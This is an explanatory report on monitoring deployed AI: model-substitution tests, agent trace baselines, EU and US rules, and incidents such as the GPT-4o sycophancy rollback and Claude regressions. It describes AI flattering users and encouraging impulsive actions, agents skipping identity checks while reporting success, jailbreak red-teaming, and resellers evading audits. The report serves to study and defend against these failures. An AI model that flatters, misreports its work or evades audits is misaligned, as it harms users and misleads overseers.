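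The method finds such prompts by trial and error, sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those whose answers differ. It found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. It then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a baseline and three times at each check. Three answers to a tied prompt will all be the same a quarter of the time by chance, but the probability of this happening for five independent prompts at once is 0.1%.

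On an extended version of the same benchmark, B3IT scored 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year, while model equality testing scored 0.88 and cost $67. The researchers also ran B3IT daily on 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one case, the provider Together AI had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one, which its public changelog confirmed.

These methods detect harmless changes as readily as harmful ones. A bank could run one every hour for a few dollars a year and, when it raises an alarm, run the full set of test prompts.

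### Checking which model a reseller provides

Some customers buy access through resellers, who can save money by substituting a cheaper model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, published a test for this in October 2026. It asks the model to pick a number, letter or colour from a short list. Models have different favourites, so the frequencies identify them fairly well. The test compares the reseller's frequencies with those of a trusted endpoint for each of five prompts and combines the five p-values with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest:

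C = average of tan((0.5 − p) · π), combined p = 0.5 − arctan(C) / π

If the p-values for five prompts are 0.001, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the combined value is 0.005, so one revealing prompt is enough even if the other four show nothing.

The researchers tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another and report high detection rates with 250 requests per audit. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in their cost analysis. But for some models, a small change in the settings made the test reject the right model, so a rejection alone isn't enough evidence to accuse a reseller of fraud.

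A reseller can also substitute the cheaper model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and describes the answers as a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε) · P + ε · R

where P is the advertised model's distribution, R the substitute's, and ε the share of requests that the substitute handles. Suppose the advertised model picks "7" 60% of the time and the substitute 20%. If the substitute handles a quarter of requests, "7" comes up 50% of the time. The difference from the expected rate is then 10 points instead of 40, and detecting it takes roughly 16 times as many requests. A dishonest reseller might also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model. Customers can make this harder by varying the prompts and mixing them with ordinary traffic.

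### Baselines for an agent's steps

An agent does more than answer. Suppose the bank has one that replaces lost cards by looking up the customer, checking the address, blocking the old card and ordering a new one. The trace records each of these steps, so the bank can keep baselines for the whole run:

| Measure per run | Normal week | This week |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of steps | 6 | 9 |
| Tool calls that fail | 2% | 11% |
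| Average cost | $0.04 | $0.07 |
| Runs that end with a card ordered | 94% | 93% |

The completion rate has hardly changed, and customers may have noticed nothing. The other rows suggest that a tool has become unreliable and that the agent keeps retrying it until it works. An engineer could probably find the cause within minutes by splitting the failures by tool. The bank needs a separate baseline for each type of task, because a week with more address changes will have longer runs even if nothing is wrong. It also needs a new baseline when it switches models, since a better model may finish the same task in four steps.

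An agent's final answer can look correct even when an earlier step was wrong. If the agent orders a new card before verifying who is asking, the conversation still ends with "Your new card is on its way", and a judge that sees only that message will approve it. Naveed and colleagues list other problems that may not show in the final answer, including endless loops, unnecessary tool calls and partly completed tasks.

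The bank should verify in every trace that a successful identity check came before any card order, because averages won't reveal a check that is missing in three runs out of a thousand. It should also confirm in its own database that the task was completed, rather than rely on the agent's report. Model judges are more useful for questions that need interpretation, such as whether the agent had good reason to waive a fee, and they need the full trace to answer them.

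### Stopping a failing run early

Checking traces afterwards doesn't help the customer whose run is going wrong now, so some systems use a verifier, a model that scores the run after each step. Stopping whenever the score drops below a limit can stop a run that is going well, because the longer a run is, the more likely its score is to dip below the limit by chance.

E-valuator, the method by Sadhuka and colleagues that applies a betting test to an agent's steps, is designed for this problem. Its starting assumption is that the run will succeed. After each step t, it calculates how much more typical the scores so far are of failed runs than of successful ones:

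M_t = p(scores | failure) / p(scores | success)

Nobody knows these two probabilities, but a simple classifier trained on past runs can estimate the chance g that the current run will succeed. Bayes' rule then gives

M_t = (1 − g) / g × (share of past successes) / (share of past failures)

Suppose 60% of past runs succeeded. At the start, g is 0.6 and M is 1. If g has fallen to 0.3 after three steps, M is 0.7 / 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 3.5. If g has fallen to 0.1 after five steps, M is 13.5. The method stops the run when M passes the limit chosen from earlier successful runs.

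Sadhuka and colleagues tested it on six sets of mathematics and general or medical questions, with two tool-using agents and one reasoning model. These are the results on one set, HotpotQA, with the permitted rate of false alarms set at 40%:

| Rule | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score with a fixed limit | 84% | 60% |
| Betting test without the adjusted limit | 84% | 41% |
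| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier's score with an adjusted limit | 36% | 12% |

E-valuator caught the most failing runs of any rule that stayed within the 40% limit, both here and on the other datasets. Still, few businesses would accept a monitor that stops almost a third of good runs, and E-valuator would catch fewer failures under a stricter limit.

Stopping runs early also saves money but lowers accuracy. On a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator used 84% of the usual tokens, while the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 49%. The simpler verifier rules needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. This tradeoff might suit a company with millions of cheap tasks, but a bank would probably do better to pass suspicious runs to a person than to abandon them.

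The method learns from runs labelled by whether the final answer was correct. A run that orders the right card without checking the customer's identity would count as a success, so the bank would still need either its rule about identity checks or different labels.

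## What do laws and regulators require?

The bank in the example monitors its systems because failures cost it money. For some systems, laws also require logs and monitoring, or regulators recommend them. The European Union has the most detailed rules but has postponed most of them.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers systems for uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The second covers AI in products already regulated by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

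The bank's loan model is therefore high-risk. Its fraud model isn't, because the entry on credit scoring in Annex III exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Its chatbot normally isn't either, unless the bank uses it for something on the list, such as deciding who gets a loan.

The original law would have applied most of these duties from August 2, 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and changed the timetable:

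| Duty | Article | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | 12 | December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Human oversight | 14 | the same |
| Log retention by providers | 19 | the same |
| Monitoring and log retention by deployers | 26 | the same |
| Post-market monitoring by providers | 72 | August 2, 2026 |
| Reporting of serious incidents | 73 | August 2, 2026 |

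The last two rows follow the general start date, which the amendment did not change, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also shows. But the amendment did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, among others. On a plain reading, Articles 72 and 73 are already in force but cover almost nothing until December 2027.

The amendment gives two reasons for the delay: the technical standards are late, and so are the national authorities that will enforce the law.

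Many older systems will remain exempt from the high-risk duties even after those dates. If a lender puts a loan model into service in November 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Further copies of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption is awkward for monitoring, because a model that nobody has changed for years is a likely candidate for drift.

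### What the logs must contain

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after release.

The article sets no further requirements for a loan model, and it doesn't mention the score, the threshold, the model version or the eventual outcome. A lender could probably defend keeping a much less detailed record than the snapshot described earlier, but it would then struggle to investigate a fault.

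Only one kind of system has a list of minimum fields. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, must log:

- when each use began and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result.

These fields would let an investigator check for false matches. They wouldn't show how many people on the watchlist the system missed, because they include inputs only from searches that produced a match. A police force that kept only the legal minimum could estimate the system's precision but not its recall.

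The international standards bodies ISO and IEC began drafting standard 24970 for AI system logging. International standards don't automatically fit EU law, though. One study that Rao and colleagues cite found that the ISO standards it assessed define "AI system" differently from the AI Act.

### How long to keep them

The law divides responsibility between two kinds of organisation. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both provider and deployer.

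Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Under the wording for deployers in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Keeping logs for six months is enough to check most card fraud decisions but too short for loans, since many borrowers default later than that. The phrase about the system's purpose arguably requires the lender to keep logs longer, but a lender that looks only at the six-month figure will delete them too early to check its decisions against those later defaults.

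The words "under their control" also matter if the bank rents a model that runs on the provider's servers, because the provider may then hold most of the logs. The bank should secure access to them in the contract, since it may need them after a dispute with the provider.

### Human oversight and monitoring by deployers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override or stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

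Article 26, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires anyone to measure how often these people catch the system's mistakes. Trained reviewers often accept wrong advice, so a bank could satisfy both articles and still have oversight that hardly works.

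Deployers have three further duties that bear on monitoring:

- They must make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A lender that starts advertising to students would have to ask whether its model suits them.
- They must monitor the system's operation by following the provider's instructions for use, and pass relevant information back to the provider.
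- If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities.

How well a deployer can fulfil its duty to monitor depends on the provider's instructions. Article 13 requires these to state the system's expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, which gives the deployer a baseline. If the provider of a loan model declares that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 78% of the time, the lender can check the model's performance on its own loans against that figure. But the law doesn't define how far below 78% is too far. A bank that complies with the internal-governance rules in EU financial law is treated as having fulfilled the duty to monitor.

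The amendment also makes it easier to monitor models for bias. To find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a lender needs to know its applicants' ethnicity, but EU data protection law generally forbids processing such data. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers use it to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic data, would suffice. They may not pass the data on, and must delete it when they have corrected the bias or when the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first. A lender that later wants to check whether the bias has returned will have to justify collecting the data again. The article does not require deployers to look for bias.

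### The provider's monitoring plan

*Article 72* requires a provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can check whether the system still meets the law's requirements. This monitoring must be proportionate to the risks.

This duty could catch failures that no single deployer can see. Suppose a provider sells the same loan model to 40 lenders, and each normally has 20 defaults a month. If the model gets worse and the average rises to 25, each lender sees an increase of about one standard deviation, which often happens by chance. Across all 40, defaults rise from 800 to 1,000, an increase of about seven standard deviations. The provider would still have to rule out a recession, which would also raise defaults at every lender. It would also need the lenders' data, and the article provides only that deployers "may" supply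 it.

Every provider must include a written monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation. The original law allowed the European Commission to impose a standard template, but the European Union has removed that power so that providers can fit the plan to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. Providers that wait for the guidance will have those three months to design, build and test their monitoring.

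### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities. These incidents include deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment.

A summary of the Commission's draft guidance by the training company AI CERTs gives the deadlines, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident:

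- two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for anything else.

The Commission opened a consultation on this draft and a reporting template on September 26, 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. Some reports go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority, mainly when the same company made both the AI system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

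A decline in performance is not an incident by itself. If a hospital model's recall falls from 80% to 60%, the provider has nothing to report until it finds a likely link to one of the listed harms. The deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider with poor monitoring can report a death months after it happened and still meet the deadline. Incident reporting therefore depends on the monitoring under Articles 26 and 72.

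### US banking guidance has changed

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the supervisory letter that American banks had based their model monitoring on for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the two other federal bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC.

The new guidance separates two activities that the bank in the example already carries out. Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened, as the bank does when fraud reports arrive after 60 days. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients and markets change. The daily chart of flags is an example of ongoing monitoring, and a review after the launch of the student card would be another.

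If the analysis finds large errors, or deviations that persist beyond the bank's own thresholds, the guidance suggests adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model, or applying an overlay, which is a manual correction to the model's output. The bank should decide beforehand how it will respond to problems. It should also monitor models it buys, even when the vendor won't reveal the code or data.

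How much monitoring a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines the size of the business it affects and the purpose it serves. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model and watch for signs that it is becoming material. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, but the new text leaves the frequency to the bank.

The guidance has three large gaps from the point of view of AI monitoring:

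- It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers the fraud model but not the chatbot or the agent that replaces lost cards, although the regulators still expect the bank's general risk management to govern them.
- It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks come in only if they depend heavily on complex models.
- It is not enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

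The guidance's definition of a model also excludes simple rules. When the bank switches from its fraud model to a fallback rule, the guidance stops covering its decisions just as they are probably getting worse. The bank should still monitor them.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdraws several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. It also announces a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, so further guidance may follow.

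The new guidance recommends documentation and an inventory of models but sets no retention period, though other laws do. Under Regulation B, which implements the US ban on discrimination in lending, a lender must generally keep a consumer's application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. That is about four times the EU minimum for logs, and long enough to observe many defaults.

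### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that diagnoses or treats patients as a medical device. According to Dolin and colleagues, its guidelines for such software emphasise continuing evaluation, including prospective and statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. Such guidelines are recommendations, but every manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused, normally within 30 days. The FDA can also make monitoring a condition of authorising a particular device.

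As in the EU, incident reports can easily miss a gradual decline, because a doctor has little reason to blame the software for one more missed diagnosis.

A significant change to a device normally needs a new FDA review, so a manufacturer that retrains its model to correct drift could wait months for permission to release the update. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers avoid this wait with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

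For example, a plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining on data from newer patients, provided that the new version detects at least 85% of cases in a fixed test set and does no worse than the old one in any age group. The manufacturer proposes these conditions, but must keep to them once the FDA has agreed. Because the plan governs only updates, it doesn't by itself ensure that anyone notices when the existing version gets worse.

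Few manufacturers seem to have planned for surveillance after deployment. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for it. The figure has become a popular argument for stricter rules, and Dolin and colleagues use it that way, but they report it second-hand. It also counts tools with plans rather than tools that are monitored. A hospital may check a tool whose manufacturer has no plan, and a manufacturer may neglect the plan it has. The figure doesn't cover tools registered since their paper appeared in 2025. It is reasonable evidence that surveillance plans were rare, but it doesn't show how many tools were failing.

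### US federal agencies

Federal agencies follow a memorandum from the White House budget office, OMB M-25-21 of April 2025. Its strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, monitor it afterwards for declining performance and harmful effects, train the people who operate it, and give those affected a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these minimum practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum leaves the choice of metrics and limits to the agency.

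### Why experts distrust the available methods

Agencies and banks have few official instructions on how to monitor AI. NIST published the study by Rao and colleagues as AI 800-4 in March 2026, but it catalogues problems and does not set a standard.

The researchers held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first two had 33 federal officials and 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 participants from NIST's AI consortium. (The study reports over 250 participants in total, but these figures add up to 216.) The team also collected 87 papers, starting from 23 and following their references. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

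The researchers identified six categories of monitoring: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. Compliance and infrastructure received less attention than the others. Interaction with people took up a larger share of the workshops than of the papers, which the researchers said may mean that academics have neglected it.

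The lack of trusted guidelines and standards came up in every category. One participant complained that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Some wanted agreed baselines and limits that would trigger a review, and some didn't know what they were supposed to do after finding an anomaly. Participants also mentioned the shortage of reliable ground truth, the cost of monitoring, and customers who won't pay for it.

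Their main difficulty with compliance was finding out what to monitor, because rules differ between countries and keep changing. One asked how anyone could trust companies to check their own compliance after so many failures.

The study is good evidence that informed people lack agreed methods. It can't show how common each problem is, because the participants were not a random sample and the team worked from notes without recordings. It also focused mostly on generative AI, where the shortage of methods is worst. For predictive models, control charts and confidence sequences have well-understood error rates, but there is no agreement on which to use or how large a decline to tolerate.

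### Comparing the rules

| | Who monitors | What to keep | Limit on performance | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider and deployer | Automatic logs, at least six months | None in the law | Mostly postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US bank guidance | The bank, even for models it buys | Documentation and a list of models, no set period | Each bank chooses | Current but not enforceable |
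| FDA rules | Manufacturer | Records of complaints and reportable events | Only in a device's own authorisation or change plan | Incident reports are mandatory, most monitoring is not |
| OMB M-25-21 | The agency using the system | Documentation of the minimum practices | Each agency chooses | Binding on agencies |

None of the four sets a general numerical threshold for accuracy, drift or the rate of false alarms. The 0.1 and 0.25 limits for the population stability index are banking customs, and a bank can't cite the current federal guidance to justify them.

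There is good reason not to set a fixed number. A recall of 80% may be excellent for card fraud and unacceptable for a cancer test, and a fixed number would also push companies to choose whichever test set gave the best result. But if each organisation sets its own limit, it can choose one so loose that no alarm ever goes off or, worse, choose it after seeing the results.

The FDA's change plans come closest to solving this, because the manufacturer has to set its limit in advance and justify it to someone outside the company. The bank could voluntarily do the same by committing in writing, before release, to investigate if recall falls below 75%. It could also explain how a decline of that size would harm its customers and have someone outside the modelling team approve any later change to the limit.

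## Does monitoring catch failures in practice?

There is little evidence of how often organisations' monitors catch real failures. Naveed and colleagues looked for it in their November 2026 review of 94 sources, of which 78 present a monitoring method or tool and 16 report practitioners' experience. Nine of the 78 evaluate the monitor in live production, 24 report a test on stored data or under controlled conditions, and 45 give no formal evaluation.

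### What the 2026 review found

The figure of 45 is partly a result of what the review included. Thirty-nine of the sources are product websites, where few people would expect a controlled trial. Academic publications do much better:

| Evidence for the monitor | Academic publications | Websites, preprints and other sources |
|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 |
| Stored data or controlled conditions | 13 | 11 |
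| Live production | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 54 |

A third of the academic publications in the review report a live test. The review left out methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used, so this figure doesn't apply to the many detectors that exist only in research papers.

Evidence is scarcest for generative AI. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 33 are product websites, which tend to advertise the scale of their business. Coralogix claims that over 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise claims to have monitored more than 10 billion model outputs. Neither number measures how many faults the product found or missed. Sentry's claim that customers resolve incidents 20% to 30% faster is more useful to a buyer, but Naveed and colleagues found no formal evaluation behind it.

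Existing evaluations mostly measure technical performance, such as detection accuracy and speed. Few measure whether staff made better decisions or the business lost less money.

Sources most often reported difficulty finding the cause of a problem (31 sources), followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills (30). Few of the tools help trace a fault from one component to another. Most cover only one or two parts of the system, so when the cause lies elsewhere, such as in a faulty server, they may detect the symptom but have no data on the cause.

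Only two of the 94 sources monitor concept drift, although it can ruin the bank's fraud model without changing the model's inputs. The automated responses are also limited, mainly to blocking an output or retraining the model, and neither is the right repair when payment amounts arrive in cents.

These counts reflect what people wrote about, which may differ from what they do, because a bank with an excellent monitor, for example, has little reason to publish a paper on it.

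### Two live evaluations

*AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that had been running on most of LinkedIn's AI models for over a year. The monitor records each model's inputs and scores, then calculates daily statistics for them, such as the average and the share of missing values.

A neural network then forecasts each statistic from the previous 14 or 28 days and the day of the week. The forecast excludes the latest three days so that a new fault doesn't immediately affect the baseline. A second network, trained on examples labelled by the models' owners, estimates the probability that a deviation is a real anomaly. The monitor flags a value only if it falls outside the forecast range and this probability is at least 20%. Optional filters exclude small deviations, deviations that last only a day, and models that handle less than 3% of a product's traffic. Owners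 receive one email per model, even if several of its inputs look wrong.

The researchers tested the system on production data from more than 1,000 models. The data contained 18 periods in which owners had identified worrying behaviour or worked on a real performance problem:

| Method | Problems detected | Share of alarms that were real | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlerTiger without filters | 18 of 18 | 47% | 35 minutes |
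| AlerTiger with all filters | 17 of 18 | 50% | not reported |
| Prophet, a common forecasting tool | 18 of 18 | 44% | 14 hours |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical model | 17 of 18 | 45% | 1 hour 28 minutes |

These percentages imply that AlerTiger raised about 38 alarms without filters, 20 of them false. The filters removed about three false alarms and one real one, leaving about one real problem for every false alarm. That is a good ratio, since the alarms in the earlier bank example were worth investigating even though only 15% were real. Prophet was almost as accurate as the neural networks, so their main advantage was speed.

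The perfect detection rate is less convincing. A monitor that catches 85% of problems in the long run would have about a 5% chance of catching all 18. More importantly, the test counts only problems that the owners knew about, so a failure that neither they nor the monitor noticed doesn't lower the score. If the owners learned of some problems from the monitor's emails, a high detection rate was almost guaranteed. The test also doesn't show how quickly the monitor reacts, because an alarm on any day of a problem period, which could last up to a week, counts as a success.

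Xu and colleagues also describe two cases in which the monitor raised an alert. In one, nine of a model's inputs changed. The owners traced this to a redesign of the user interface, which had altered the format of the tracking data and left gaps in some members' records. They retrained the model on the new format, and a business measure improved significantly. In the other case, several inputs had the same value for every member during the release of a new model. Default values in the live system caused this, and the team fixed them before continuing the release. Both were data faults, which input monitoring is best at catching. Xu and colleagues don't report how long either fault lasted.

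Naveed and colleagues also count Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) among the live evaluations. The paper tests filters that block dangerous requests to a language model and dangerous answers from it. On real traffic, the filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%.

The live test therefore measured false alarms and cost. To measure detection, Anthropic had testers spend an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version of the filters. None found a single technique that extracted detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But that version also refused too many harmless requests. The low refusal figure comes from a later version, which Anthropic tested against automated attacks. In many live evaluations, detection is likewise harder to measure than false alarms, because harmless cases are plentiful but real failures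 are rare and nobody has a complete list of them.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic is an American company whose software stores many hospitals' medical records. Its sepsis model uses data from these records, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to calculate a new risk score every 15 minutes.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared a sepsis model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays with the patients' outcomes. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of these stays. At the threshold they studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so its precision was 12% and its recall 33%. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics. For most of the others, the alert added little to what doctors had already done.

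Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in the model's documentation, but the researchers measured 0.63. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning the threshold changes the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it can't raise the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Independent researchers exposed the problem, but their study of hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 did not appear until June 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were using the model. A drift monitor might never have detected the problem, because the model may have performed this badly in Michigan from the first day. To discover that, a hospital has to compare the model's results with the developer's stated accuracy as well as with the model's earlier results at that hospital.

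The early pandemic caused a more sudden problem. In another 2021 study, Wong, Singh and colleagues compared daily alerts at 24 hospitals in the three weeks before and the three weeks after their first COVID-19 cases. Daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, so a chart of total alerts would have made the change look much smaller.

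Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. It is unclear how many were false. Hospitals had postponed planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis.

Epic later revised the model. In October 2022, the medical news site STAT reported that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and was advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

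### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

Before releasing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI had comments from testers and results from offline evaluations and A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one.

The first warning came from testers, some of whom found the model slightly "off" before its release, according to the article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* Their instructions covered tone and style but not sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI released the model anyway because the offline evaluations showed no problem and the A/B tests were positive. Users then complained that the model was obsequious.

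OpenAI reacted quickly. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company released the update on April 25 and began rolling it back on April 28. By then, the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Even three days is a long time for a service with 500 million weekly users, the figure given in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

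The A/B tests failed because they measured users' approval, which flattery can raise. A larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The company had no release test for sycophancy, and it gave the numbers more weight than its testers' unease, which turned out to be the best evidence available.

OpenAI promised to change its training methods and the model's system prompt, let more users test updates before release, and broaden its evaluations. It also decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when its metrics were good. That last change may matter most, because it lets a tester's vague concern count against a release before anyone has found a way to measure it.

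### Claude's infrastructure bugs

Anthropic checked new releases of Claude with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and tried them on a small group of users first. It also had users' feedback and, within its privacy limits, their conversations. None of these checks caught the three bugs of August and September 2025 in time:

| Bug | Began | Fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | September 4 | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 |
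| A server setting was wrong | August 25 | September 2 | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| A compiler mishandled the choice of tokens | August 25 or 26 | September 4 to 12, depending on the model | The most likely token sometimes dropped out |

Users noticed problems weeks before Anthropic opened its investigation. In *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, Anthropic thanked users on September 9 for detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs. The first bug had begun five weeks earlier. Anthropic finished installing the fix for that bug on its own platforms on September 16 and was still installing it on Amazon's cloud service when it published its account.

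The routing bug shows why an overall benchmark can miss a serious fault. It first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Suppose the model answers 80% of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly when requests go to the right server and 40% when they go to the wrong one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.3 points to 79.7%, but chance alone typically moves the measured score by about 1.3 points. The bug affected 16% of requests in its worst hour, on August 31. At that rate, the expected score would be 73.6%, a drop that would be easy to detect if someone ran the benchmark on the live system during that hour.

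About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the bug worse. Complaints jumped the same day, but engineers didn't immediately connect them to the change. They had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes, and the version fields in a snapshot are meant to provide one.

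The compiler bug was harder to diagnose. An earlier workaround had hidden it until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reverted the change there anyway. That was sensible, because reverting was easy and finding proof could have taken weeks.

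Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on its production systems. It also added a simple test for unexpected characters before each release. This test would probably have caught the second bug, which much more elaborate benchmarks had missed.

### The Claude Code regressions

Seven months later, Anthropic again had evaluations, feedback and reports from its own staff, who use Claude Code in their work. It compared new versions with old ones before releasing them. Three changes still made the product worse:

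| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 | 34 days |
| Old reasoning deleted from resumed sessions | March 26 | April 10 | 15 days |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 | April 20 | 4 days |

Users were again the first to notice. Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. Meanwhile, some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and others complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response (Fortune, 2026). A technology executive quoted by LeadDev pointed out that Anthropic's full explanation came about seven weeks after the first change.

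InfoQ concluded that internal checks had failed to catch any of the three problems, which is a little unfair in the first case. Anthropic's tests had shown that less reasoning made the model slightly less capable but much faster, and the company decided the trade-off was worthwhile. It misjudged what users wanted, which a more sensitive monitor wouldn't have corrected.

The second problem was a bug. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to save money and time. Instead, it deleted reasoning again at every later step of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by employees all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.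 After engineers started working on it, they took more than a week to confirm the cause.

The bug also prevented the software from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of how often resumed sessions reused stored text might have helped reveal the bug, since it could have shown a sharp fall without anyone having to judge the quality of the answers.

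Weeks of testing had revealed no problems with the third change. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance, and they withdrew the instruction at once. A drop this small is easy to miss. If the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 2,900 tasks for each version, using separate samples. Testing both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number.

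One customer, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, did her own monitoring by analysing 6,852 of her stored Claude Code sessions, which contained 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become quicker to edit files, read them first less often, and reasoned less deeply. InfoQ judged that these symptoms fitted the causes Anthropic later identified, though Anthropic didn't confirm every claim.

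Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team disputed part of her analysis. In February, Anthropic had stopped displaying Claude's reasoning by default, which he said changed only what users saw, not how much the model reasoned. Anyone who measures a system through its logs can mistake a change in what the logs contain for a change in the system. The count of files read before an edit is less vulnerable to this mistake than the length of the displayed reasoning.

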